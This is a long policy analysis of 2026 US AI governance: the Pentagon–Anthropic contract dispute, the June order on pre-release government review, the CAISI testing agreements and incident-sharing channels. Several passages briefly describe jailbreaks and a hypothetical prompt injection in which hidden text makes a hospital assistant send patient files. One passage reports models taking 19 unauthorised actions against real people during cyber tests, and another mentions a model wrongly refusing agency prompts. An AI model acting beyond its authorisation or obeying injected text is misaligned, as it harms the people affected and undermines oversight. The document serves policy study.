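The best argument for the Pentagon holds even if Anthropic is not a saboteur. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* summarises its argument that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. A supplier that can withhold, alter or put conditions on a critical tool creates a risk for military operations even if it means well. A commander who has built a plan around a model needs to know before a crisis if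 the supplier understands "autonomous" more broadly than he does. And because only a few companies make frontier models, restrictions they all adopted would amount to a defence policy that nobody had voted for.

The government's lawyers also argued that AI models are too vast and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate like a piece of hardware (Huamani, 2026, *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance,’ and that’s illegal*). This worried two of the three appeals judges as well. Katsas called the model unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

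The argument from opacity would also rule out whichever model replaces Claude, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models. The fear that Anthropic could withhold the tool is more serious. It does not apply to the version already in use, which Anthropic could not alter or switch off, but it is more plausible for future versions. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the D.C. Circuit thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates. A military that depends on a model will want updates, so it has to trust the company that makes them.

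Michael has also described the restrictions as wider than the two at issue in court. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, relayed in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, and that the Pentagon's suppliers are mostly weapons developers. If so, Claude would be useless to much of the defence industry under those terms. But according to the record before Lin, Anthropic had offered to drop everything except the two bans, and the military had used Claude to pick targets.

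### The case for Anthropic

Explaining Anthropic's position on weapons, Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. He presented this as knowledge of how the model fails, not as a challenge to the department's expertise in running operations. The Pentagon can reply that it can run its own tests, and that Claude's errors should be compared with those of frightened and tired soldiers. Even so, a buyer that ignores its supplier's warning about a product's limits takes a considerable risk, and in this case civilians would bear part of it.

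Anthropic argues that surveillance law has fallen behind. Suppose an agency may lawfully buy records of people's movements, purchases and public posts. Until recently, it would have needed thousands of analysts to combine these records into a profile of every resident of a city, and that cost protected people more than any statute did. With a capable model, the agency could do this cheaply without breaking a law. A clause that permits all lawful uses wouldn't prevent it, because the gap is in the law itself. Anthropic's refusal to take part doesn't stop Congress from acting or the Pentagon from asking another company, which is a reply to the objection that closing the gap is a job for legislators and that a software company has no mandate to do it.

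The third argument is that a seller may choose its terms. The seller's restriction is not a veto if the customer can leave. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from. Amodei also said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation. The argument would be much weaker if Claude were the only model that could do the job, but in 2026 it wasn't. I give the argument a lot of weight against the blacklist, though it doesn't show that the Pentagon should have signed Anthropic's contract.

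### What the other suppliers accepted

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. In a statement of principles on 8 July, the company said that its Pentagon contracts exclude mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems and high-stakes automated decisions (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). OpenAI also supports legislation on the riskiest military uses.

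On paper, OpenAI excludes every use that Anthropic wanted to exclude, plus one more. This is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's order to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. One possible explanation is that OpenAI's exclusions restate what the law and Pentagon policy already forbid, in which case the Pentagon gave up nothing by accepting them. "Mass domestic surveillance" might, for example, mean only surveillance that is already illegal. Another is that the Pentagon gave OpenAI terms that it had denied to Anthropic. OpenAI's summary is too short to show which explanation is right. Readers would need to see the contract's definitions and know who decides what they mean.

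Even less is publicly known about Google. Michael has named Google's Gemini, alongside OpenAI's models, as a replacement for Claude on classified networks. If officials followed the January order, Google's contract also contains the "any lawful use" provision. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the other vendors had never raised the same concerns.

Outside the Pentagon, federal procurement rules do not yet appear to require such a clause. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, proposed one in March 2026. Baker Botts' *GSA’s New AI Clause* explains that the draft would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and overridden any conflicting commercial terms. Suppliers objected, and a revised draft of 17 June pulled back from the licence, according to Crowell & Moring's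 *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) still described it as a proposal in July. A civilian agency can therefore accept a developer's usage policy, while a Pentagon official who does so has to explain how the policy fits Hegseth's order.

### Ways to write the clause

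A better contract might have prevented some of this. Suppose drones attack a US base and the commander wants Claude to direct the interceptors without a person approving each shot. The two sides could have dealt with such a case in several ways.

Anthropic used a fixed list of forbidden uses. Such a list lets planners know the limits in advance, but only if it defines its terms. Here, they could still argue over whether shooting down unmanned aircraft counts as "lethal" warfare. A list can also become outdated as models improve. Since Anthropic defended the weapons ban on grounds of reliability, the contract could have ended the ban once a model passed an agreed test. The Pentagon would then have had a way to gain the use it wanted, and part of the dispute would have been about how to measure reliability. This would have helped much less with surveillance, where a more capable model makes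 the problem worse.

The Pentagon wanted the contract to refer to existing law. The commander would then need only his own lawyers' approval, which is quick and leaves responsibility with public officials. If Anthropic had accepted this in autumn 2025, the dispute would have ended, and its customers' lawyers would have decided where both limits lay. A middle version of the contract would name particular laws and Pentagon directives and apply them as they stood on the day of signing. A later administration could then not loosen the contract by loosening a directive. But old gaps in the law would remain, so Anthropic would probably still have refused on surveillance.

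The developer could also build technical limits into the model. These work even on a classified network, where the developer can't monitor use, but the model may not be able to tell a real attack from an exercise or a permitted target from a forbidden one. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a milder form of this problem in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the issue. In the Pentagon dispute, technical limits would probably have made things worse, because a trained refusal takes away some of the military's control over the tool, which a contractual ban does not. Since the September ruling, such a refusal can also help the Pentagon justify excluding the supplier.

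The Pentagon would find it easier to accept a system that records how the model is used than one that refuses requests. Claude Gov already gives prompts a risk score, which Anthropic cannot see. An inspector with the right clearance could read the scores and investigate the riskiest prompts. That would have given Anthropic some assurance that the Pentagon was following the bans, without letting Anthropic interrupt an operation.

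Case-by-case consultation would not help the commander, because the attack will be over before the developer answers. It also comes closest to the veto that Hegseth objected to. For planned uses, though, the Pentagon could describe the task to cleared staff at the developer, hear how the model is likely to fail, and then decide for itself. This would have addressed much of Anthropic's concern about reliability, but not the disagreement over surveillance, which Amodei and Michael had failed to settle in three months of emails.

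The remaining option is a neutral body to settle disputes. The courts have done this so far, but they took more than five months to reach opposite results, and neither ruled on whether Claude was fit for a particular military task. A panel of security-cleared engineers and lawyers could have answered that question within, say, 30 days, perhaps using tests by CAISI. It could also have decided in advance whether the drone defence fell under the ban. An administration that won't give a company a veto is unlikely to give one to a panel, so the panel would probably have to make only findings of fact and leave the decision to the secretary. If both sides had also agreed to keep the existing contract running until the panel reported, Hegseth would have had little reason for a three-day ultimatum.

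I suspect agreed exit terms would have helped more than any of these. Both sides accepted that the Pentagon could leave. The contract could have required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude, with no new restrictions, for six months after either side gave notice. No contract can take away a secretary's statutory power to exclude a supplier, but this term would have removed the main reason for using that power, the fear of losing the tool in an emergency. Six months is about what the Pentagon allowed itself in March.

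## How does government review before release work, and who gets access first?

Some US agencies want to examine AI models before public release, to learn what the models can do and to repair weak systems before attackers get the same tool. CAISI tests unreleased models under agreements with individual developers, the oldest from 2024. The June order added a second review, led by the security agencies, for models unusually good at hacking.

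### Section 3 of the June order

Suppose a developer has trained a model that finds serious flaws in common software. It wants to give the model to selected partners on 1 March and to everyone else later. Section 3 of the June order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out the government's role in this process.

A model must first qualify as a covered frontier model. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for testing advanced cyber capability and to set the qualifying threshold. Because only cyber capability counts, a model that could help someone design a pathogen but had weak hacking abilities would fall outside section 3.

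The director of the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, then decides whether the model passes the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The developer can request this decision while it is still working on the model. It may have to, because the threshold is classified and officials share their assessments only "as appropriate". The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warns that developers may not know in advance whether their models qualify, and that outsiders cannot comment on the criteria as they usually can on a federal standard. A developer that requests a decision has to tell an intelligence agency about an unreleased product, which a foreign developer may find hard to explain to its own government.

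If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". This period comes before the partners get access, though news reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model before the public does. In the example, officials would get access from 30 January. If the partners then took six weeks to repair their systems, the public would get the model on 12 April, more than ten weeks after the government did.

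A draft that President Trump declined to sign in May had a longer window of 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. In the example, that window would have begun on 1 December. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the shorter window as the only major difference between the signed order and a leaked draft.

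The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. Section 2 of the order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that should get better access to cyber defence tools, including covered models where appropriate. Section 3 has no rule for disagreements. If officials want a water utility as a partner and the developer doubts the utility can keep its login details safe, the developer formally has the stronger position because it can leave the process.

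The last clause of section 3 rules out using the section as a basis for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." An analysis in Just Security argues that the administration could not have created such a requirement without a statute anyway. The clause limits only how officials may read section 3, not their powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those laws ten days later. A developer can't go to court to enforce the order's 30-day limit, because the order creates no enforceable rights.

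### What is known of the August framework

The order left the working details to a voluntary framework. A White House official said the framework was complete by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and on 4 August officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. It was unclear that day whether the text was final, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) dates its completion to August. The White House chose not to publish the framework, which was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*.

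Almost everything known about the contents therefore comes from unnamed people. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, gives the fullest account, based partly on a person familiar with the briefing and partly on other press reports:

- The framework covers only closed models, ones whose parameters the developer keeps to itself. They must also show state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national security risk.
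- Neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" has a clear definition.
- Developers should submit a version as close to launch as possible, not an early one.
- The government keeps submitted models in high-security environments and logs access in detail.
- During the review, "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff, though the phrase, which she quotes from Axios, does not settle whose employees it covers.
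- Officials from several parts of the administration run the review, instead of a single agency.

The preference for near-final versions lets officials test roughly what customers will use, with its safeguards in place, but it leaves the developer little time to make changes. If officials discover on day 20 that the model can write working exploits for hospital software, the developer has ten days to respond. In that time it can tighten a filter or shorten the list of partners, but it can't retrain the model from scratch. A review this late therefore mostly affects who gets the model and when, rather than how the developer builds it.

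The missing definitions could matter just as much. A company that matches a rival's six-month-old model could argue that its own model isn't state of the art, even if the rival's was dangerous enough to qualify. Developers also update their models often. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 less than three months after the government restricted Mythos 5. A rule that treats each such update as a new model would keep some developers under review for much of the year. The classified threshold may resolve both problems for cyber capability, but the public doesn't know which models, if any, the NSA director has designated.

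### CAISI's agreements with five developers

CAISI's testing is older and covers more kinds of danger. The centre began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had signed theirs in 2024 and have since renegotiated them to fit the administration's priorities. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes these five developers as every major American frontier laboratory, although Meta is not among them.

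By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* explains that developers often give the centre a version with reduced or removed safeguards. They do this because a refusal hides what the model can do. If a tester asks for help with a nerve agent and the model declines, the tester learns that the safeguard held this time, but not how much help a criminal would get after finding a way around it. Experts from other agencies can join the work through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. Their help should make the results more reliable, since a model's instructions for growing a bacterium may look convincing to a computer scientist but useless to a government biologist.

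The figure of 40 does not show how often a test led a developer to change or delay a model. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* points out that the government has not disclosed the terms of the agreements. CAISI also has no permanent basis in law. In June, officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews while they carried out the new order, according to unnamed Wall Street Journal sources cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

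| | CAISI agreements | June order and its framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | CAISI, with experts from other agencies | The NSA director decides whether a model qualifies; several officials reportedly run the review |
| Dangers tested | Cyber, biological and chemical | Cyber |
| Developers | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Any that volunteers, reportedly with closed models only |
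| Timing | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
| Early users | No announced role | Developer and government choose them together |

Some critics of the order think CAISI's agreements were enough. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, takes up a proposal by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that developers give CAISI access to models with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release. This would give the government time to prepare without any new legal authority. But CAISI can't by itself get a hospital or a power company to repair its systems in those weeks. The selection of trusted partners, the June order's most useful addition, is an attempt to get those repairs done.

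### Three releases in the summer of 2026

Officials were intervening in releases before they had finished the framework. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable 5, then on general sale, and to its restricted twin, Mythos 5. Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, apparently prompted the controls, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The controls barred foreigners from using the models, but everyone lost access, presumably because a public service can't reliably identify foreigners. Anthropic made the models available again after working with the government on their security.

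The legal basis was weak. American export rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But a person who could ask a model for controlled information has not yet received any. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that the Commerce Department's export bureau has said such potential access is not a release. The department might have put the models themselves on its control list, but the Trump administration had in 2025 rescinded the Biden-era rule that contained the category for model parameters.

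Two weeks later the government intervened with OpenAI, this time before the launch. OpenAI had shown officials its plans for GPT-5.6, and at their request it began on 26 June with a limited preview for a small group of partners, according to a company announcement quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July and OpenAI released the model the next day, so the restriction lasted 13 days. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, while Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the partners as entities that the government had vetted. The difference is important because a company that waits for officials to clear each partner gives up some control over who gets access, whereas one that only sends them a list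 does not.

Google's case attracted the least attention of the three. On 21 July the company said it had given the government access to 3.5 Flash Cyber before release. With early access and no public fight, this case looks the most like the procedure in the June order.

The shift from a ban after launch to quiet sharing beforehand may be partly due to differences between the models, not just steady improvement. Fable 5 was a powerful general model with a reported jailbreak, while Google's was smaller and specialised. The GPT-5.6 case does show that an early request is much less disruptive than a late ban, because nobody had built a product on the model when OpenAI delayed it, whereas Fable's customers lost a service they were using.

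### American agencies first, then British ones

Foreign governments want early access too. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, UK AISI had tested every Anthropic model before release until Mythos 5.1, which launched on 1 September without that testing. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of US organisations.

Later that month Politico reported a wider policy. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI their newest models until American agencies had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior US official said that the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners got the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British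 official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose article Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

The request concerned who would get access first. UK AISI's director told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, which fits the official's account if American agencies had finished with the model by then. Mythos 5.1 is harder to explain by the order of access, because UK AISI still did not have the model after its launch.

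On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, publicly confirmed that UK AISI would keep its access to the most powerful models before release. Asked whether this would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. His promise of access before release would still allow American agencies to get access first.

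A lasting agreement would have to set the date on which each government gets the model. In the earlier example, American agencies get it on 30 January and trusted partners get it on 1 March. UK AISI could start on either date. If a foreign government counts as a trusted partner, the June order already implies 1 March, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) found it unclear whether foreign governments qualify. The allies would also need a date on which the second tester gets the model even if the first has not finished. Otherwise, a slow American review could leave the second tester no time before launch.

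The American and British testers would also have to agree on which version to test. Suppose the American testers find a jailbreak in the second week and the developer fixes it. British testers who start in March would then be testing a different model. If they found fewer problems, nobody could tell whether the fix had worked or their tests were weaker. Both teams could avoid this by keeping the original version for comparison and agreeing on which safeguards the developer switches off for them.

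The hardest part is deciding what the first tester must tell the second. The United States has a sound reason to test first, since a government should want to repair its own systems before more people can use the model. But British hospitals run much of the same software as American ones. If the NSA uses a model to find a flaw in that software and says nothing for 30 days, the flaw stays unpatched in Britain too. Requiring the first tester to report serious flaws to the second within a few days would help Britain more than letting it start testing earlier, even if the benchmark stayed classified.

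Testing also carries risks. In July, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during cyber evaluations by UK AISI, which had given them internet access and switched off key safeguards for the tests. The US could reasonably make British access conditional on common containment rules, and Britain could ask the same of American testers. Those rules would become more important if Australia or the EU joined, since each new tester adds a place where a model could escape or leak.

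Finally, British staff may find a danger that the Americans missed. They have no power to stop an American company's launch, but they could at least have the right to present their finding to the developer and to CAISI before the launch date, and to get an answer. The best arrangement is probably to give the Americans a head start of perhaps a week, then have both teams test in parallel. Two teams with different methods will usually find more problems than one team, and testing in parallel delays the developer less than testing in turn.

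### Delay, favouritism and the models left out

Developers and investors worry most about delay. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky calls the new controls "hugely bearish" for investors. Stratfor argues that limits on release and export could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. Those rivals are competitive enough to benefit, since Chinese models already held several top places in the usage rankings of OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models.

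The delays so far have been short, though, and developers can work on the next model while officials test the current one. A 30-day review therefore moves each launch back by up to a month without making launches less frequent. The delay also gives trusted partners time to find and repair software flaws before release. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) reports that Victoria Espinel of the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, welcomed a "voluntary and phased approach" that prioritizes critical infrastructure and the repair of software flaws. The benefit depends on how many flaws the partners repair, and the delay may not be worthwhile if, for example, a utility finds 200 flaws in a month but repairs only ten.

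Uncertainty probably harms companies more than the 30-day delay does, because they can plan for the delay but not for a ban three days after launch. Investors and executives told Axios that they wanted rules instead of ad hoc decisions about access.

The objection about favouritism is harder to answer. Suppose two security firms compete for the same customers and only one is a trusted partner. For several weeks it can find flaws that its rival can't, and advertise that advantage. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use its role in choosing partners against companies in conflict with the administration. The left-leaning Center for American Progress imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access before an election and denying it to the Democratic National Committee.

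The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a fact sheet on the order, says the administration is not in the business of "picking winners and losers". OpenAI's treatment gives this some support, since the company had to hold back GPT-5.6 despite having a Pentagon contract and no public quarrel with the president. But OpenAI received only a request, while Anthropic received a ban three months after the Pentagon had blacklisted it. Security concerns or hostility could explain the difference, and outsiders can't tell which without an agreed test.

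Choosing partners jointly is a weak protection here, because a developer won't argue hard about the list if it fears the government. It would be better to set criteria in advance, such as whether an applicant operates essential services and can keep the model secure, and to give each rejected applicant a written reason. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would go further by moving oversight of frontier models to a civilian-led framework. That would also address the NSA's awkward position in the present arrangement. The agency breaks into foreign networks as part of its work, so it has its own uses for a model that excels at hacking.

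Open-weight models appear to be one of two groups that escape review altogether. Officials largely left open-source developers out of the August preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Some of Nolan's sources think this helps companies trying to catch up, because they face fewer obstacles. Others fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. The exclusion seems backwards for safety, because review before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one. If officials find a danger in a closed model after launch, the developer can still restrict access, as Anthropic did in June, but the developer of an open-weight model can't.

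The US government can't expect Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot AI to submit their models to the NSA, and a rule that bound only American open-weight developers would put those developers at a disadvantage. CAISI can test a Chinese open-weight model without permission once it is online, but defenders then get no early access. For American developers, a voluntary review before publication would be a sensible minimum. Companies that work with open weights told Nolan that they did not know whether they could submit a model, which the administration could clarify in one sentence.

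The other gap is internal use. The June order times its review from a planned release, so a model that a developer uses only internally is never reviewed. This is a practical problem, since an unreleased OpenAI model was involved in the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The reported limit on employees' access, if it applies to the developer's own staff, would help for at most 30 days, and staff may have used the model for months before the limit began. It would be better to extend CAISI's agreements so that developers notify the centre when they first give a new model internet access or let it run unsupervised for long periods, whether or not they plan to sell it. CAISI would then need more staff to test many more models, including some that developers soon abandon.

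## What do companies and agencies tell each other, and through which channels?

Pre-release review lets officials examine a model once, shortly before launch, but much of what they need to know emerges at other times. A customer may find a jailbreak months after launch, or an intelligence agency may learn that a foreign group is trying to steal a model. Companies and agencies can share such information through several channels, most of them voluntary.

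### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" by timing, direction and purpose, though people often use the terms interchangeably.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing, usually before anything has gone wrong | After an incident, within a set period | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
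| Direction | Back and forth among companies, researchers and governments | Usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containing and repairing the damage |

Suppose a developer discovers a trick that makes its model write working attacks on hospital software. Warning other developers about the trick is information sharing. If criminals use it against a hospital, the law may require the developer to notify an authority, which is incident reporting. Closing the criminals' accounts and helping the hospital recover is incident response.

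A rule that suits one of these activities can harm another. If every warning to a rival triggered a legal duty to report, the developer's lawyers would advise it to share less. The Forum therefore recommends narrow definitions of a reportable incident and voluntary channels for near misses. This would also suit the companies that fund the Forum, since each could decide which near misses to disclose. But the Forum's concern about volume is reasonable, because an agency that receives a notice about every odd chatbot answer could easily overlook a serious incident, such as one involving a hospital.

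The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Forum warns that tight deadlines produce unreliable reports if the reports must explain the cause. Sending a short notice first and the analysis some weeks later would avoid most of this problem.

### What rival developers share

The sharing agreement that the Forum's members signed in March 2025 covers only major risks to national security and public safety, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It has three categories:

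- Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety or security. A company might pass on a new jailbreak so that the others can check whether it works on their models too.
- Threats are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it. A company might share the network addresses of a group that tried to steal its model's parameters.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale. A company might report that its new model can help with a step in making a nerve agent that defeated earlier models.

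Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models, improving safeguards and planning for incidents. For example, a company that learns of a jailbreak that works on a rival's model can test it on its own filters but can't use it to market its own products.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* listed security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols among what members had shared. In May, the Forum added that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms. The Forum has also arranged for researchers at other member companies to hear about some findings directly, including jailbreaks that Anthropic published and OpenAI's reports on malicious users. It has used its members' information-sharing agreement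 to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could help either a researcher or an attacker.

Neither update gives the number of exchanges or describes a single case, so outsiders can't tell whether a member warns the others within an hour or after six months, or whether it withholds its most embarrassing flaws. The Forum has a good reason to keep the contents secret, because a collection of working jailbreaks would be very useful to criminals. But it could publish how many warnings members sent and how long the typical warning took without helping them.

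The agreement also doesn't cover developers outside the Forum, such as xAI. In February the Forum said it intended to try voluntary sharing with other frontier companies.

Members also have a commercial reason to share information. In distillation, a company trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. Developers often do this with their own models, but a rival can do it without permission, using thousands of accounts. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, warned a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that the student can acquire the teacher's capabilities without its safeguards (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Press reports in April 2026 described American developers exchanging signs of such copying. These exchanges could help because a rival that spreads its questions across three companies may look like an ordinary customer to each of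 them.

The Forum's May paper doesn't mention distillation, so it is unclear how much of this sharing happens under the 2025 agreement. Meserole told the subcommittee in June that clearer guidance on distillation would be "especially valuable", because companies need to know what they can share under competition and export control law.

### Briefing an agency

Developers usually brief government on their own initiative. The Forum describes these exchanges as informal, with both sides agreeing on what is useful to share. A briefing might cover a new capability, a new kind of threat or early results from the developer's own red team.

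Suppose a developer's testers find that an unreleased model can take over the controls of a simulated water plant. The developer's briefing to the responsible agency should include how often the model succeeded, which safeguards the testers had switched off, what equipment they simulated and when the company plans to release the model. It should also estimate when rival models, especially open-weight ones, will be able to do the same. If that estimate is six months, holding back this model only delays the threat, and the agency should use that time to get water companies to fix their controls.

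Officials also need to see how model capabilities change over time. Meserole argued that the cyber skills of the spring 2026 models should not have surprised anyone. In 2024, a system built on a language model found and patched a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database. In 2025, researchers at Berkeley used general-purpose models to find 15 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, and Google's Big Sleep system found about 20 more. These projects used different methods, so their counts don't form a consistent series, but an official who heard about each one at the time would have had a fair idea of what the 2026 models would be able to do.

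It is much less clear what the agency may do with a briefing. It could test the model, warn water companies, ask the developer to delay the release, or pass the information to officials with power over the developer. Meserole asked for clear guidance on how agencies treat information that companies volunteer, including when the public could obtain it. Developers have reason to worry about how agencies treat such information, because in June, Amazon's report of a jailbreak apparently prompted export controls on Anthropic's models.

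It would help if the developer and the agency agreed in writing, before the briefing, on who will see the information and for what purposes. The Forum's list of permitted uses is a reasonable starting point. The agency could promise not to use a voluntary briefing as grounds for fining the company, though no agency can promise to ignore an imminent attack on a water plant.

Agencies can also brief companies. If an agency learns from intercepted messages that a foreign group is targeting a developer, it can often give the company the group's network addresses without revealing how it got them. If the warning makes no sense without the source, the agency needs to brief someone at the company who has a security clearance.

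### CISA's playbook and the Traffic Light Protocol

For attacks on AI systems and flaws in them, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has a more settled procedure. It published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025, drawing on two tabletop exercises with companies and other agencies. Suppose a company sells hospitals an AI assistant and finds that hidden text in an uploaded document can make the assistant send patient files to a stranger. The steps are roughly these:

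1. The company reports the problem voluntarily. It describes what happened, how it found out, which systems are affected and what it has done so far, and it marks how far CISA may pass the information on.
2. CISA checks the report and compares it with others. A similar report from a bank might show that the flaw lies in the underlying model instead of the hospital product.
3. CISA works out who else needs to know, such as other hospitals, the model's developer or a foreign partner agency.
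4. CISA acts on the report. It can warn likely victims, help the vendor coordinate a fix or publish an advisory.

The playbook describes actions that CISA may take but is not required to take, and it creates no new duty for companies to report. Its main value is that companies can learn before a crisis what to put in a report.

The marking in step 1 follows the Traffic Light Protocol, which security teams around the world use. The current version, from the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), has four colours and a stricter form of amber.

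| Label | Who may see the information | Example from the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Only the individual recipients | The full working attack, for the CISA analysts on a call |
| Amber + strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | Technical traces for CISA's own security team |
| Amber | The same people, and clients who need to know | A warning that a cloud company can pass to the hospitals it serves |
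| Green | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | A description of the attack for hospital security teams |
| Clear | Anyone | A public advisory once a fix is available |

If CISA wants to share something more widely than the label allows, it has to ask the source for permission, which can waste hours in an emergency. A company that marks everything red protects itself but stops CISA from warning a hospital that might be attacked next. It would do better to send two documents at once, with the working attack marked red and a short warning marked green.

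The labels depend on trust. They are not government classifications, and FIRST states that they have no effect on freedom of information laws. A company that ignores a label may face no legal penalty, but others will probably share less with it in future.

### Two proposals for early warning

CISA's procedure works best when someone has found a flaw or suffered an attack. In 2024, two groups of researchers proposed channels for earlier warnings that a model has developed a dangerous capability.

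*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reporting system modelled on software security, where a person who finds a flaw tells a coordinator, who tells the people able to fix it. A developer or outside tester who found a dangerous capability would report it to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would check how serious it was and alert the agencies responsible for defending against it. For example, the coordinator would alert health officials to a model that could help design a pathogen, and the energy department to one that could attack power grids.

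*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report safety-critical information to other companies and civil society as well as to government. Sharing it this widely would give more people the chance to spot a mistake, but would also increase the risk that a dangerous finding leaks.

Neither proposal became a national system. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Since then, federal agencies have mostly learned about dangerous capabilities through voluntary testing or from developers who chose to disclose them. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but these incidents usually happen after the test results that could have warned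 of them.

Parts of the idea remain in the Forum's exchanges about capabilities of concern and in the NSA director's review of models with unusual cyber skills. The June order also created a coordinator like the one O'Brien and colleagues wanted, but for software flaws rather than dangerous model capabilities.

### Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws

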